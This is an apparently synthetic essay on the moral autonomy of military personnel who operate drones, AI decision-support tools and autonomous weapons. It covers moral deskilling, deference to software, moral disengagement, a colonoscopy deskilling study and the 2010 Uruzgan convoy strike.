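# Moral autonomy and individual judgment in military personnel who operate AI-enabled and remotely operated systems

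## What moral autonomy means for someone under orders

Moral autonomy is a person's capacity to judge for themselves what is right, for reasons they can give, and to act on that judgment. The idea is hard to apply to soldiers because they work under orders, which can include orders to kill. This difficulty has become more pressing as armed forces rely more on remotely flown drones, software that sorts and recommends, and weapons that select targets once someone has switched them on to find and strike targets. An operator here is anyone who directs, supervises or acts on the output of such a system, including a drone's camera crew, the analyst who passes on a software alert, and the commander who approves the attack.

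Official policy assumes that these personnel will exercise judgment. Kuennen (2023), in *Developing Leaders of Character for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the American rule that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase leaves open what this judgment consists of and whether anyone will exercise it. According to Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will use the machines as a pretext for surrendering their own responsibility for judgment. Assessing that risk requires an account of what they would be surrendering.

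### Moral autonomy and machine autonomy

Military writers mostly use the word "autonomy" for machines, to mean a system's ability to carry out a task without human input at that moment. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an Australian Army article, defines it as the ability to select and execute actions towards a commander's intent without continuous human direction. This is much less demanding than moral autonomy, because a system can meet the definition without any view on whether the task is worth doing.

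The Israeli Harpy is a munition that circles over a set area, searches for enemy radars and attacks one when it finds it. In one setting, it does this without any human supervision. If it attacked a radar beside a crowded clinic, the philosopher Erich Riesen would call that a malfunction or a mistake. In the Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he argues that such machines cannot commit war crimes because they inherit their goals from the people who build and send them. Riesen opposes a ban on these weapons, so this view is not just an argument made by their critics.

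His standard for moral autonomy is high because it requires the capability to choose the principles and goals that guide one's life. A sergeant on a night shift did not choose the war or the mission, but may still have a good deal to judge. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) quotes a definition of human moral agency that comes closer to the sergeant's position: the capacity to make "contextual, evaluative judgments" about right and wrong while keeping responsibility for what one then does. The word "contextual" is important because the person judges a particular case on its facts.

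*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) points out that machine autonomy comes in degrees. Moral autonomy does too, and more of one need not mean less of the other. An operator can supervise a highly automated weapon closely, or steer a drone by hand all night purely out of habit.

### Judgment and obedience

Many soldiers believe that they must set aside their own moral agency when they enter service and that their oath overrides other moral concerns, according to an essay in Boston Review. The political scientist Samuel Huntington's classic justification is that the military profession can do its work only if each level can command the instant and loyal obedience of the level below. Soldiers do lose much of their say over where they live, what they wear and how they spend the day, and an army could hardly function otherwise. But a person can lose much of this personal freedom and still think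 for themselves about right and wrong.

Two gunners fire on the same order. One fires because it is an order. The other fires because she has considered that her superior has reports she lacks, that a battery whose members reopened every decision would get its own side killed, and that nothing she can see suggests a problem. The law may support her. Walker-Munro's *Superior Orders* explains that service members in Australia may presume an order lawful unless it is clearly illegal. An onlooker could see the difference between the gunners only if the situation changed, because the second gunner knows what would make her stop and is watching for it.

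Independent judgment differs from disobedience, so counting refusals does not measure it. If no one in a unit ever objects, its members may have judged their orders sound or may never have questioned them. Huntington's point about speed keeps some force because judging an order takes time and a firefight allows little, but the gunner did most of that thinking beforehand.

People who judge for themselves can also judge badly. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a decision he made in August 2009, when his US Army Ranger platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander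 that the decision and the responsibility were his.

Ramos concludes that lethal decisions in close combat must stay with people. His story alone doesn't support that conclusion, since people made every error in it, and he acknowledges that software able to flag contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome. The story still shows moral autonomy, because Ramos could say what he had relied on and did not pass the decision to the snipers who had given him bad information.

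### What a person still decides

How much room an operator has for judgment depends on the equipment. With a remotely operated system, such as an armed drone, people at a distance control the sensors and the weapon. Distance changes what they can see and feel, and machines may do much of the observing, tracking and flying, but the crew and its commander still choose the target and decide whether to strike.

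A decision-support system is software that detects, labels, ranks or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person. It might mark a vehicle on a screen as a probable rocket launcher, or rank twenty possible targets by importance. The operator decides whether to believe the label and whether to attack, but never gets to decide about anything the software left off the screen. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* distinguishes decision support from what it calls decision delegation, where a system carries out actions once someone has authorised it.

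Delegation goes furthest with an autonomous weapon system. According to *Meaningful Human Command*, the most cited definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which describes a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The human decision comes earlier, when someone chooses to activate the weapon in a particular place, for a particular time, against a particular class of object. A supervisor may then monitor the weapon. For example, the US Navy's Aegis system can complete an engagement by itself in its Auto-Special mode, while the crew watches and can call it off. Specialists describe such a crew as "on the loop". A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot fire without their positive action, and out of the loop when the Harpy operates at its most independent.

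*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* reports growing agreement that human judgment may be exercised in advance. Riesen treats whether this is enough as an empirical question. People decide beforehand, for example, what counts as surrender or how much collateral damage they will accept, and engineers then find out whether a weapon can apply those decisions reliably. This is fair but incomplete, because even a reliable weapon would apply a judgment about the situation its users imagined, which may differ from the situation it encounters.

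The distinctions between these systems are unclear. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely conflate the narrower categories. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would treat the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as itself a weapon system. It also reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days. Diplomats are moving more slowly. In November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva gave itself until 2028 to work out a possible accord, without committing to binding rules, according to the Associated Press report in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

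These arguments can apply together to an operator at a single console. A crew flying a drone remotely may watch its video through software that labels what the camera picks up, and so use two of the three kinds of system at once.

### Where drills run out

Operators learn their equipment largely through tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), the standard ways of fighting and using equipment that military training drills until people can carry them out when tired and frightened. In Australian artillery, for example, a computer now generates the firing data, which saves time, but someone must verify the data by hand against maps and safety traces (drawings that mark out danger areas) before the guns fire. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* commends this arrangement for gaining speed while keeping the commander accountable. It is a good procedure, because it can catch a wrong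 digit and gives the battery grounds for confidence that the shells will land where it intends. However, the check does not address whether anyone ought to shell that spot.

The core of that question is legal and comes from the just war tradition, the long debate over what justifies a war and what limits bind those who fight it. Wiggins (2026) notes that some trace the tradition to St Augustine. Two of its rules matter most to an operator.

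The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian property. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand that the civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The law sets no fixed ratio of civilian lives to military advantage.

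Drills do cover some of this. A procedure may require a look at the list of protected sites, an estimate of the blast radius, or a call to a lawyer. Each step preserves a moral judgment that somebody made earlier and wrote down, but the operator still has judgments to make. A procedure can yield an estimate of three civilian deaths, and a person must still decide whether that is "excessive" for this target today. Procedures also leave gaps in distinction. In an example from Ramos, a child crouching at the roadside could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and the drill for confirming a target depends on someone being able to tell which.

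Armed forces draw roughly this line when they distinguish training from education. Training prepares people for tasks where an instructor can specify the correct performance in advance and check it. Education prepares them for situations nobody has specified by having them give reasons and test those reasons. The two overlap, however. Kuennen, following Aristotle, thinks people acquire character through repeated practice, so some moral education will look a lot like training.

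### The four parts of the capacity

The American psychologist James Rest held that moral behaviour depends on four components: moral sensitivity (noticing that something of moral weight is at stake), judgment (deciding what to do about it), motivation (caring about that more than about competing aims) and character (carrying it through). The components influence one another and need not follow in strict order, but a person strong in three of them can still fail through weakness in the fourth. Kuennen applies Rest's model to officers who use AI and concludes that rules have limits. A moral theory may help someone deduce the better course, he argues, but it cannot make them sensitive to everything that matters in a situation or give them the will to act.

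In a hypothetical case, a drone's sensor operator, who aims its cameras and targeting laser, is tracking a white pickup truck. Software has labelled the truck hostile after matching it to one that left a rocket-launching site two hours earlier. The commander has approved an attack on condition that the crew confirms the target. The drone must leave in three minutes to protect a patrol elsewhere. The operator works through the standard checks and finds that the truck's type and colour fit, the coordinates agree, and no protected building stands near the road. Then the truck stops at a well, and two small figures climb down from the back and start filling water cans.

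Noticing is difficult because the figures are only a few pixels high and the software has labelled the truck, not them. The operator has to see that they might be children, and has to find it odd that a rocket crew on the run would stop for water. An operator who misses this won't feel they did anything wrong, because they ticked every item on the checklist.

To exercise judgment, the operator has to consider the two legal questions. The first is whether this is the truck from the launch site. The software matched two sightings across a two-hour gap, and a family fetching water would explain everything now on the screen. If it is the right truck, the second question is whether the harm to whoever is standing beside it would be excessive compared with the advantage of stopping one rocket crew. Neither answer is obvious. Rocket crews also need water, fighters have children, and if the truck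 is let go, people may die where the next rocket lands. One conscientious operator might want to wait for the figures to move clear and then strike, while another might want to call off the attack. Either could be exercising moral autonomy, provided they can give reasons that go beyond the software's output.

Even if the sensor operator judges that the attack should not go ahead now, other motives may compete with that judgment, such as wanting to be quick, not wanting to seem timid in front of the pilot, or not wanting to be the person who let a rocket crew escape. Motivation also depends on feeling that the decision is partly one's own. Kuennen describes a 2022 workshop in El Paso where cadets, students, philosophy teachers and Air Force personnel discussed a case in which a target-identification tool had contributed to civilian deaths. They debated for half an hour whether the analyst,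 the software's developers, the senior leaders who adopted it or the operator bore most responsibility. A young officer had the last word: "The commander." Kuennen largely agrees, and the answer is defensible as a statement about command, but the sensor operator could also use it as a reason to stay silent.

The last step is to act on that judgment, with perhaps a minute and a half remaining. The operator has to say "hold, possible children at the vehicle" to people who are waiting to hear "confirmed", and may have to repeat it when the commander asks how sure they are. An operator who withholds confirmation for good reason is doing the assigned job, not disobeying, because the approval depended on the crew's confirmation. The commander might ask for another camera angle, give up the attack, or listen to the reasons and order the strike anyway. In that last case, the operator faces a further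 question about the law and the authority to refuse. Even the first "hold" takes some nerve and a clear voice, and someone who reasons very well in a classroom may have neither.

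## How moral skill is gained by practice and may be lost to automation

Aristotle held that people acquire character through repeated practice, which implies that they need occasions to practise. The philosopher Shannon Vallor drew on this view in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) to warn that if machines take over the decisions through which soldiers learn to use force ethically, soldiers may stop learning. She called the loss of moral skill through lack of practice "moral deskilling". The term "deskilling" comes from the sociology of work, where Harry Braverman wrote in 1974 about how automated machine tools affected machinists' skills.

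### Vallor's argument

Vallor argues that people learn moral skills through practice. Someone becomes honest by first copying an honest person, and after enough truth-telling can see for themselves whom to tell, when, and how much. She thinks people learn to use force ethically in the same way, and that reading does not replace practice. A person can study just war theory and the laws of war at length and still handle a real case badly.

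Her next premise is that practical wisdom and the military virtues depend on skills learned in this way. Practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronesis*) is the trained ability to see what matters morally in a particular situation and to respond well. A soldier uses it to judge what courage or compassion requires toward the people involved. A soldier without the skill will go wrong even with the best intentions. But skill alone doesn't make anyone virtuous, since a soldier may know how to treat prisoners decently and do it only when an officer is watching.

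Vallor then argues that automation removes opportunities to practice. Approving or vetoing a machine's decisions requires a much narrower set of skills than making them. Some systems in use in 2013 already gave their supervisor only a fraction of a second to intervene, and planners expected one person to oversee dozens or hundreds of drones. Such a supervisor might have less discretion than an air traffic controller. Software that picks targets raises the same problem even if soldiers carry out the attack. Vallor's example is an algorithm from the US military academy at West Point that ranked members of a terrorist network by their value as targets and tended to put mid-level lieutenants above top commanders. She asks what moral qualities an officer would need if the job were only to pass such rankings along accurately.

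She concludes that the skills may decay even where a human supervises. To overrule a decision competently, a person must have made many similar decisions, got some of them wrong, and been corrected by someone more experienced. The first supervisors of an automated system could draw on what they had learned before it arrived, but their successors would lack that experience, and requiring a human on the loop would not provide it.

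Vallor grants, for the sake of argument, that machines might one day make these decisions better than soldiers do, with fewer civilian deaths. She would still consider the loss of moral skill serious, because she thinks military virtue keeps soldiers within the moral community they fight for and makes a decent peace possible afterwards. She is less certain that the loss will happen, and calls deskilling "an empirical question" that depends on how people use a particular technology. She also accepts that an army could deskill its officers without machines, by training them to follow legal templates and decision trees.

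She also does not think technology must have this effect. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (Vallor, 2015), she argues that it can also build moral skill, although she doubts that market and cultural forces currently favour this. She had already made suggestions in the 2013 paper, such as software that draws soldiers' attention to morally important features of the battlefield or shows them how well their pattern of decisions fits norms of restraint. In the case of the white pickup, a program of the first kind would mark both the truck and the two figures at the well.

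### Whether only war can teach it

How much automation threatens moral skill depends on how people acquire that skill. Vallor wrote in 2015 that soldiers can acquire the military virtues only in the actual context of war, not in a classroom "or even in a simulator". Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, quotes this passage and argues that it treats military virtue as having nothing in common with the courage or honesty of civilians.

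He finds that implausible because most soldiers see too little combat to form habits from it. If military virtue could be learned only in war, few soldiers would have any to lose. That would also undermine civilian control of the armed forces, since legislators with no experience of battle would have no basis for judging what their soldiers do.

Hovd's main example is Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot whom Vallor herself admires. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in the Vietnamese village of Son My, in what became known as the My Lai massacre. Thompson, who was supporting the operation, saw what was happening and landed his helicopter between the advancing troops and fleeing villagers. Hovd notes that Thompson came from a family in segregated Georgia that valued discipline and denounced racism. His upbringing also included the Boy Scouts and active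 involvement in the Episcopal church. One biography can't establish what made Thompson brave, but this one makes it hard to believe that he learned in Vietnam that he should protect those villagers.

Vallor's first premise still holds in a weaker form. Hovd accepts that a decent person entering a new situation has to learn what is going on, and may need new practical skills before their character is of any use. A kind and honest recruit will care about children at a well from the first day, but may need months of watching video to recognise them. Practice on the job therefore matters most for learning to notice what is happening. People bring more of their motivation with them from civilian life, so automation can do less to weaken it.

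### Loss through the institution

Hovd keeps the idea of deskilling but thinks soldiers are more likely to lose skill because technology changes their institutions. Soldiers act through an organisation that gives them roles, rules and equipment, and part of their skill is fitting into that organisation. He compares them to basketball players. In 1951 the American professional league widened the lane in front of the basket from 6 to 12 feet, which curbed very tall players such as George Mikan. Mikan's body and technique had not changed, but they were less effective under the new rule.

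Armed drones changed the rules in a comparable way, according to Hovd. They made air strikes cheaper and removed the risk to pilots, so the United States could carry out many more of them. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the strikes by arguing that nothing about the technology itself was contrary to the laws of war. Hovd objects that this view hides the scale of the strikes. Civilians who live for years beneath armed aircraft suffer a harm that no assessment of a single strike will include. An operator can judge every strike conscientiously and never be in a position to see that harm. Hovd therefore expects deskilling to appear first among military leaders, who answer for the whole campaign.

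He is also less troubled than Vallor if moral knowledge moves from people into procedures and equipment, so long as the institution keeps it. One example is the rule that a crew must confirm a target before anyone fires. But that rule protects the family at the well only if someone in the crew can recognise a family, so the institution still depends on the individual skill that concerns Vallor. Hovd's account also stretches the word "deskilling", because his leaders may have lost no ability and instead face a situation that their abilities don't fit. Tests of individual soldiers would not detect this mismatch. Someone would have to examine what the organisation asks before it approves a campaign and whether anyone is responsible for adding up the results.

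### Whether rules could take the place of virtues

If individual virtue is fragile, armed forces could rely on it less and write stricter rules. *Virtues and Rules in War* (Rebera and Wood, 2025) responds to several philosophers who have proposed something like this for soldiers who fight at little risk to themselves. Robert Sparrow argued that the traditional virtues no longer serve a purpose for a drone pilot thousands of kilometres from danger, who has nothing to fear and so does not need courage. Marcus Schulzke argued that rules make conduct more uniform and easier for superiors to check. He thought it fair to give remote pilots more rules, and more demanding ones, because they often have time to interpret a complicated rule, while a soldier under fire may not.

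Rebera and Wood reply that rules are clear only in easy cases, where a person of good character would also know at once what to do. In a hard case, the rule needs as much interpretation as the virtue. For example, a crew told to "strike only a confirmed target" may still have to decide whether a match between two sightings, two hours apart, amounts to confirmation. If a rule gives a clear answer where a thoughtful person is torn, Rebera and Wood take that as a reason to distrust the rule. They also reject the claim that remote pilots have no use for courage, since a pilot may fear letting comrades down or doing wrong.

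They also argue that practical wisdom, as they define it, is not exclusive to virtue ethics or any other moral theory. Someone who judges acts purely by their consequences needs it, and so does someone who follows rules. This supports Vallor's warning. Hovd doubts that Aristotle's text supports Vallor's picture of moral skills as a foundation on which virtues grow, but her warning does not depend on that picture. If every approach to military ethics needs practical wisdom, and practical wisdom needs practice, then losing the practice is a problem whichever approach an army teaches.

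Rebera and Wood raise a difficulty for Vallor's claim that technology takes away practice in moral judgment. Soldiers at low risk typically have more time, less stress and fewer distractions than soldiers in a firefight. They are better placed to think a moral problem through, so Rebera and Wood would hold them to a more demanding standard. Vallor describes a different job, in which a supervisor has a fraction of a second to decide. A crew that watches a house for six hours may get more practice in moral deliberation than an infantryman gets in a month, while the supervisor of a system that shoots down missiles gets almost none. How much operators learn depends on how much time the system gives them and how much of the decision it leaves to them.

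New equipment also calls for new skills. Rebera and Wood mention judging a machine's estimate of whether an attack would be proportionate, and not trusting an algorithm over the word of a junior colleague. They also describe a case in which drone pilots showed mercy. In 2023 a Russian conscript, Ruslan Anitin, put up his hands and pleaded with the Ukrainian drones that were hunting him along a trench. The pilots hesitated, officers of their brigade conferred, and the drones guided him into captivity. The pilot who first made contact with him later said that he had felt sorry for him. The case shows that pilots can feel compassion for someone they see only on video. It reveals little about how pilots' own safety affects their compassion, because by Rebera and Wood's account Ukrainian drone pilots work near the front and in almost constant danger. Crews who fly drones from another continent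 are a better test of that effect.

Filler regards much of the ethical anxiety about military AI as misplaced, because artillery and strategic bombing separated soldiers from the harm they do long before military AI existed. This reply has some force against worries about distance, but it doesn't address Vallor's argument, which is about who decides. Soldiers using long-range guns were far from the results of their decisions, but they still had decisions to make.

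### Deference as a habit

Two restatements from 2026 change the argument in useful ways. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), instructors at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, are concerned more with decision-support software in a headquarters than with weapons. Vallor describes the loss of occasions for judgment, whereas Ringquist and Thompson describe officers who still have those occasions but don't use them. An officer who repeatedly accepts the software's recommendations can form a habit of accepting them, even when the recommendations are excellent and the headquarters makes better decisions than it used to.

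Ringquist and Thompson connect this with Aristotle's *akrasia*, or weakness of will. An officer may know that she should think a recommendation through, but take the quick answer anyway because it is late and the answer is probably right. They also see the opposite fault, a lack of prudence, in an officer who routinely ignores a tool that would improve decisions. They want staffs to practice planning both with and without AI, partly because commanders will sometimes have to work without it.

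In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, Güneysu draws on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who tried in 1973 to explain how ordinary people come to take part in massacres. Kelman identified authorization (people stop judging an act because an authority has approved it), routinization (the work is broken into small mechanical steps) and dehumanization (people no longer see the victims as individuals). Güneysu expects autonomous weapons to encourage all three. Soldiers may treat a weapon's output like an order from a seasoned veteran after a run of successes, and they see the people it kills as numbers.

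This adds a way for moral judgment to fail without a lack of practice. A soldier could keep her moral skills but not use them because she no longer thinks the decision is hers. *Silicon Valley Goes to War* (2021) makes the related claim that the speed of digital systems leads personnel who work with them to take on a logic of optimisation and become less able to decide as moral agents. More practice would help a soldier whose skill has decayed, but one who has handed over responsibility may need a commander to return it.

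Güneysu offers limited evidence for his theory. He sees early signs of moral deskilling among Israeli soldiers in Gaza, and cites reports that some of them ridiculed the dead and the bereaved. But he also names other causes, including older rules of engagement and a wider acceptance of violence, and says researchers have yet to establish how much of the dehumanization comes from AI. Without a record of how the same units behaved before they had the software, no one can tell whether their conduct got worse. Ringquist and Thompson also discuss Israel's targeting systems, but expressly decline to judge whether the leaders involved lost any moral skill.

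Guha and Galliott, in *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, question whether deskilling is a suitable tool for analysing autonomous weapons, and Güneysu quotes them as calling Vallor's expectation "speculatively observed". He also reports the ethicist Nigel Biggar's view that soldiers will end up "differently skilled". Güneysu replies that studies have documented deskilling in civilian occupations such as nursing, so it should be expected in armed forces too. Those studies are a good reason to look for it there, but civilian research is mostly about technical skills, and the dispute is over whether moral skills are lost in the same way.

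### What would count as evidence

Deskilling is a change over time, so a single test cannot reveal it. Researchers would have to test a group of operators before they began using a system, let them work with it for some months, then take it away and test them again on cases of similar difficulty. They would also need a comparison group that spent the same months without the system, because people change for other reasons, such as exhaustion or a new commander.

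Choosing what to measure is harder. Researchers could show operators recorded missions with added details, such as a child's bicycle beside a door. Assessors could note who saw the bicycle, what reasons each operator gave for striking or waiting, and who spoke up. Marking only the final decision would be a mistake, since two conscientious operators can disagree about it.

Even this would miss part of what worries Vallor, because a veteran may keep skills that a recruit who has always had the software never gains. To test this, researchers would have to train some recruits with the software and others without it, then compare how both groups perform without it.

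Vallor, Hovd, Güneysu, and Ringquist and Thompson report no such measurements of military personnel. Australian shoot/no-shoot experiments examine how a machine's advice influences people while they have it, not what they can do after they lose it.

### The endoscopists

The closest measured analogy comes from medicine. In August 2025 the Polish physician Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, using a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The researchers examined how well doctors who had grown used to the software performed without it.

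*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that researchers compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all performed by the same 19 doctors. The share of procedures in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

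The Hospitalist adds that once the centres had the software, colonoscopies were randomly assigned to use it or not, so the doctors could not reserve the unaided procedures for particular patients. But the doctors themselves were not randomly assigned to have the software or go without, and there was no comparison group. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the season, the mix of patients or some wider trend could account for part of the fall. The review found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

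Some research points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had learned with such software got better results in later colonoscopies than doctors who had learned conventionally, though it studied only six people. Researchers in Norway have since run a prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, because so little evidence existed on whether doctors gain or lose skill over time.

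Finding an adenoma is most like noticing, the first part of moral judgment. A sensor operator who has grown used to labels might search the unlabelled parts of the picture less carefully, and so miss the figures at the well. Budzyń and colleagues, quoted in Scientific American, also suggested that continuous exposure to AI can leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it. If that is right, the doctors may have been as able as ever to spot adenomas, and they would resemble Güneysu's soldier who leaves the decision to the machine. The detection rates alone don't show whether the doctors lost skill or motivation.

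The comparison is weaker for the rest of moral judgment. A laboratory can establish whether a growth was an adenoma, so a doctor's errors can be discovered and a hospital can track its detection rate monthly. Armed forces have no comparable test of whether three expected deaths were excessive, and an operator may never learn who was standing beside the truck. A decline in moral judgment would therefore be much harder for armed forces to detect and harder for operators to correct.

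Doctors and soldiers also practice their skills differently. Doctors look for adenomas only at work, where they do it repeatedly. Most soldiers seldom decide whether to kill anyone, but in ordinary weeks, on duty and off, they have to be honest with a superior or stand up for a colleague. If Hovd is right that military courage is a form of ordinary courage, soldiers still practice some of it on those occasions, whatever the software does. Months of working with automated labels might then weaken an operator's ability to recognize what is on the screen more than her willingness to object to what she sees.

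## What remote operation does to drone crews' moral judgment

Armed drone crews can be thousands of kilometres from the people they watch and may kill. Some writers predict that safety and screens make killing feel unreal, so crews stop applying their own moral standards to it. Others predict that crews watch people so closely, and for so long, that killing them weighs more heavily on the crew than it would on a fast-jet pilot. Both predictions are mainly about what crews feel. The surviving transcript of a crew's conversation from a 2010 strike in Afghanistan gives a better view of how one crew made its judgments.

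### The screen as a moral buffer

The first prediction is based on the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of "moral disengagement", his term for the mental steps by which people switch off their own moral standards for an act. Someone who does this may still condemn cruelty in general but exempt the case at hand. Bandura described eight such steps, which change how a person sees the act, their own responsibility for it, its consequences, or the victim.

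Work in a drone control station can encourage all eight mechanisms of moral disengagement. Three of them make the act look better. Crew members can find a moral justification, which they may hear over the radio from soldiers who need protection. They can give the act a milder name, such as "going kinetic" for using lethal force. They can also compare it with something worse, such as an artillery barrage, which makes one guided missile look restrained.

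Two more steps concern responsibility. The crew can shift it onto the commander who authorises the strike, or feel that the pilot, the camera operator, the analysts and the controller on the ground each hold only a small share of it. The crew can also easily play down the consequences, because they see them on silent video and drive home after the shift. The remaining two steps concern the victims. Infrared shows people as shapes without faces, which makes them easier to dehumanise, and a crew can blame them for their own deaths by reasoning that innocent people would not be out on that road at night.

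Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est applied this theory to drone crews in *The Cubicle Warrior* (2010), whose title is their name for an operator who fights from an office booth. They argued that equipment and organisation together condition these operators to dehumanise the enemy, and they expected faster decisions to make this worse. They concluded that nobody could reasonably hold the operators responsible for their decisions. The engineer Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot, described the interface as a possible "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the effects of their actions and treat the computer as responsible.

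Royakkers and van Est make a stronger claim than Bandura's theory requires. Bandura described things people do, often with some effort. A person making excuses can sometimes notice it, or a colleague can point it out.

### Watching people for hours

The second prediction also starts from the screen, where a drone crew can follow one man for days and see him eat, work and greet his children. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, mentions two terms for the resulting bond, "empathic bridging" and "distant intimacy". He also repeats a remark by a former wing commander at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, the hub of American drone operations, that the war is "not really 8,000 miles away, it's 18 inches away".

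If crews do form such a bond, some should suffer moral injury, meaning lasting distress from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something they believe is wrong. Clinicians distinguish moral injury, which involves shame, regret and alienation, from post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which fear, flashbacks and a constant readiness for danger are prominent. According to *The role of measurement in moral injury care*, people can suffer moral injury even when they followed the rules of engagement, so a crew could suffer it after a lawful strike.

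The research Alexander cites on drone crews' mental health is mixed. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber found no significant difference between drone pilots and pilots of manned aircraft in rates of mental health diagnoses, including PTSD, depression and anxiety. Rajiv Saini and colleagues reviewed other studies and reported that drone crews consistently had more psychiatric symptoms. Both findings can be true, because pilots who have symptoms may avoid seeing a clinician for fear of being grounded, and so go undiagnosed.

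Alexander takes such studies as evidence that crews suffer moral injury as well as PTSD at similar or higher rates. However, the results he quotes concern psychiatric conditions, which night shifts and overwork can also cause. To detect moral injury, researchers have to ask what happened and whether the person thinks it was wrong. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* describes a survey of about 5,000 Canadian military personnel, over half of whom reported potentially morally injurious experiences on deployment. Those who did were significantly more likely to have had PTSD or major depression in the past year. The survey covered deployed personnel in general, so its figure cannot be used as an estimate for crews who fight from a base at home.

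Moral distress is evidence against the most extreme form of the first prediction, that crews lose all moral standards, because people without moral standards would have nothing to regret. But the psychotherapist Edward Tick, whom Alexander quotes, says that many troops who fight at a distance feel detached from the killing and may not see the enemy as human again until long after their service. Rates of distress are therefore not a reliable measure of whether crews used moral judgment during a strike, since a crew that disengaged could suffer for it years later, and another might feel little distress because it judged well.

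### The convoy in Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, US Special Forces and Afghan troops were in the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province, waiting for daylight to search it. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) reports that American personnel tracked a convoy of civilians for more than four hours that day, trying to decide whether it was friend or foe. Two US Army helicopters then attacked the convoy.

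A Predator drone crew did much of the watching from Creech. The pilot spoke by radio to an air controller, who was with the ground force commander in Khod. A sensor operator aimed the camera, and a mission coordinator read out typed messages from analysts in Florida, who were watching the same video. The analysts could not talk to the air controller directly, so what they noticed reached him only if the crew passed it on.

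The convoy's three vehicles carried more than 30 civilians. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) puts the toll at up to 23 killed and 12 injured. The geographer Derek Gregory, who reconstructed the strike from the Army's file, writes in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* that the number of victims is still unclear, though the Army made 23 compensation payments for deaths. The passengers included students, shopkeepers, men looking for work in Iran, and parents taking children to see relatives. Most were Hazaras, a group the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety.

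Major General Timothy McHale led the Army's investigation. His team interviewed witnesses over about two weeks and produced a file of more than 2,000 pages, which the Pentagon released after the American Civil Liberties Union went to court. The public file has no interview with the sensor operator. The military has not released the drone's video, so outsiders can study what the crew said it saw but cannot check how much was visible.

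### What happened to the reports of children

The analysts reported children almost three hours before the attack. The table, based on Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, compares their messages with what the pilot told the controller.

| Time | Analysts in Florida | Pilot to the ground controller |
|---|---|---|
| 05:36–05:38 | One child beside an SUV, then two | "two possible children" |
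| 05:40–05:41 | A man helping a child into the SUV | "potential use of human shields" |
| 07:10 | Vehicles leaving the area, too far from US forces to be outflanking them | Nothing of this assessment |
| After 07:30 | Two possible children, later revised to one adolescent | Children in their "early teens", then one adolescent |

The crew disliked the first report of children. The sensor operator swore and said he doubted that Afghans would have "kids out at this hour". The pilot complained that the analysts were quick to call children but slow to call a rifle. When he passed the report on, he added the word "possible". He later told investigators that the crew did this when it was unsure of an analyst's call. That is a sensible convention, but the analysts had themselves described the rifle only as possible, while reporting the children without that qualification. The controller heard about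 a "possible rifle" and "possible children" in one sentence, and could not tell that the analysts were more confident about the children.

At 05:41 the crew thought it saw a scuffle in the back of a pickup, and the pilot reported, without asking the analysts, that the convoy might be using human shields. Gregory cannot tell whether the crew had misread the man helping the child. Either way, a child's presence could now count as evidence that the adults were hostile. The crew also called the adults "MAMs", for "military-age males". When the passengers stopped for dawn prayers, the crew took this as a sign that they were Taliban. These are nearly textbook examples of Bandura's steps, including blaming the enemy for the danger to civilians and choosing a label that makes civilians sound like fighters.

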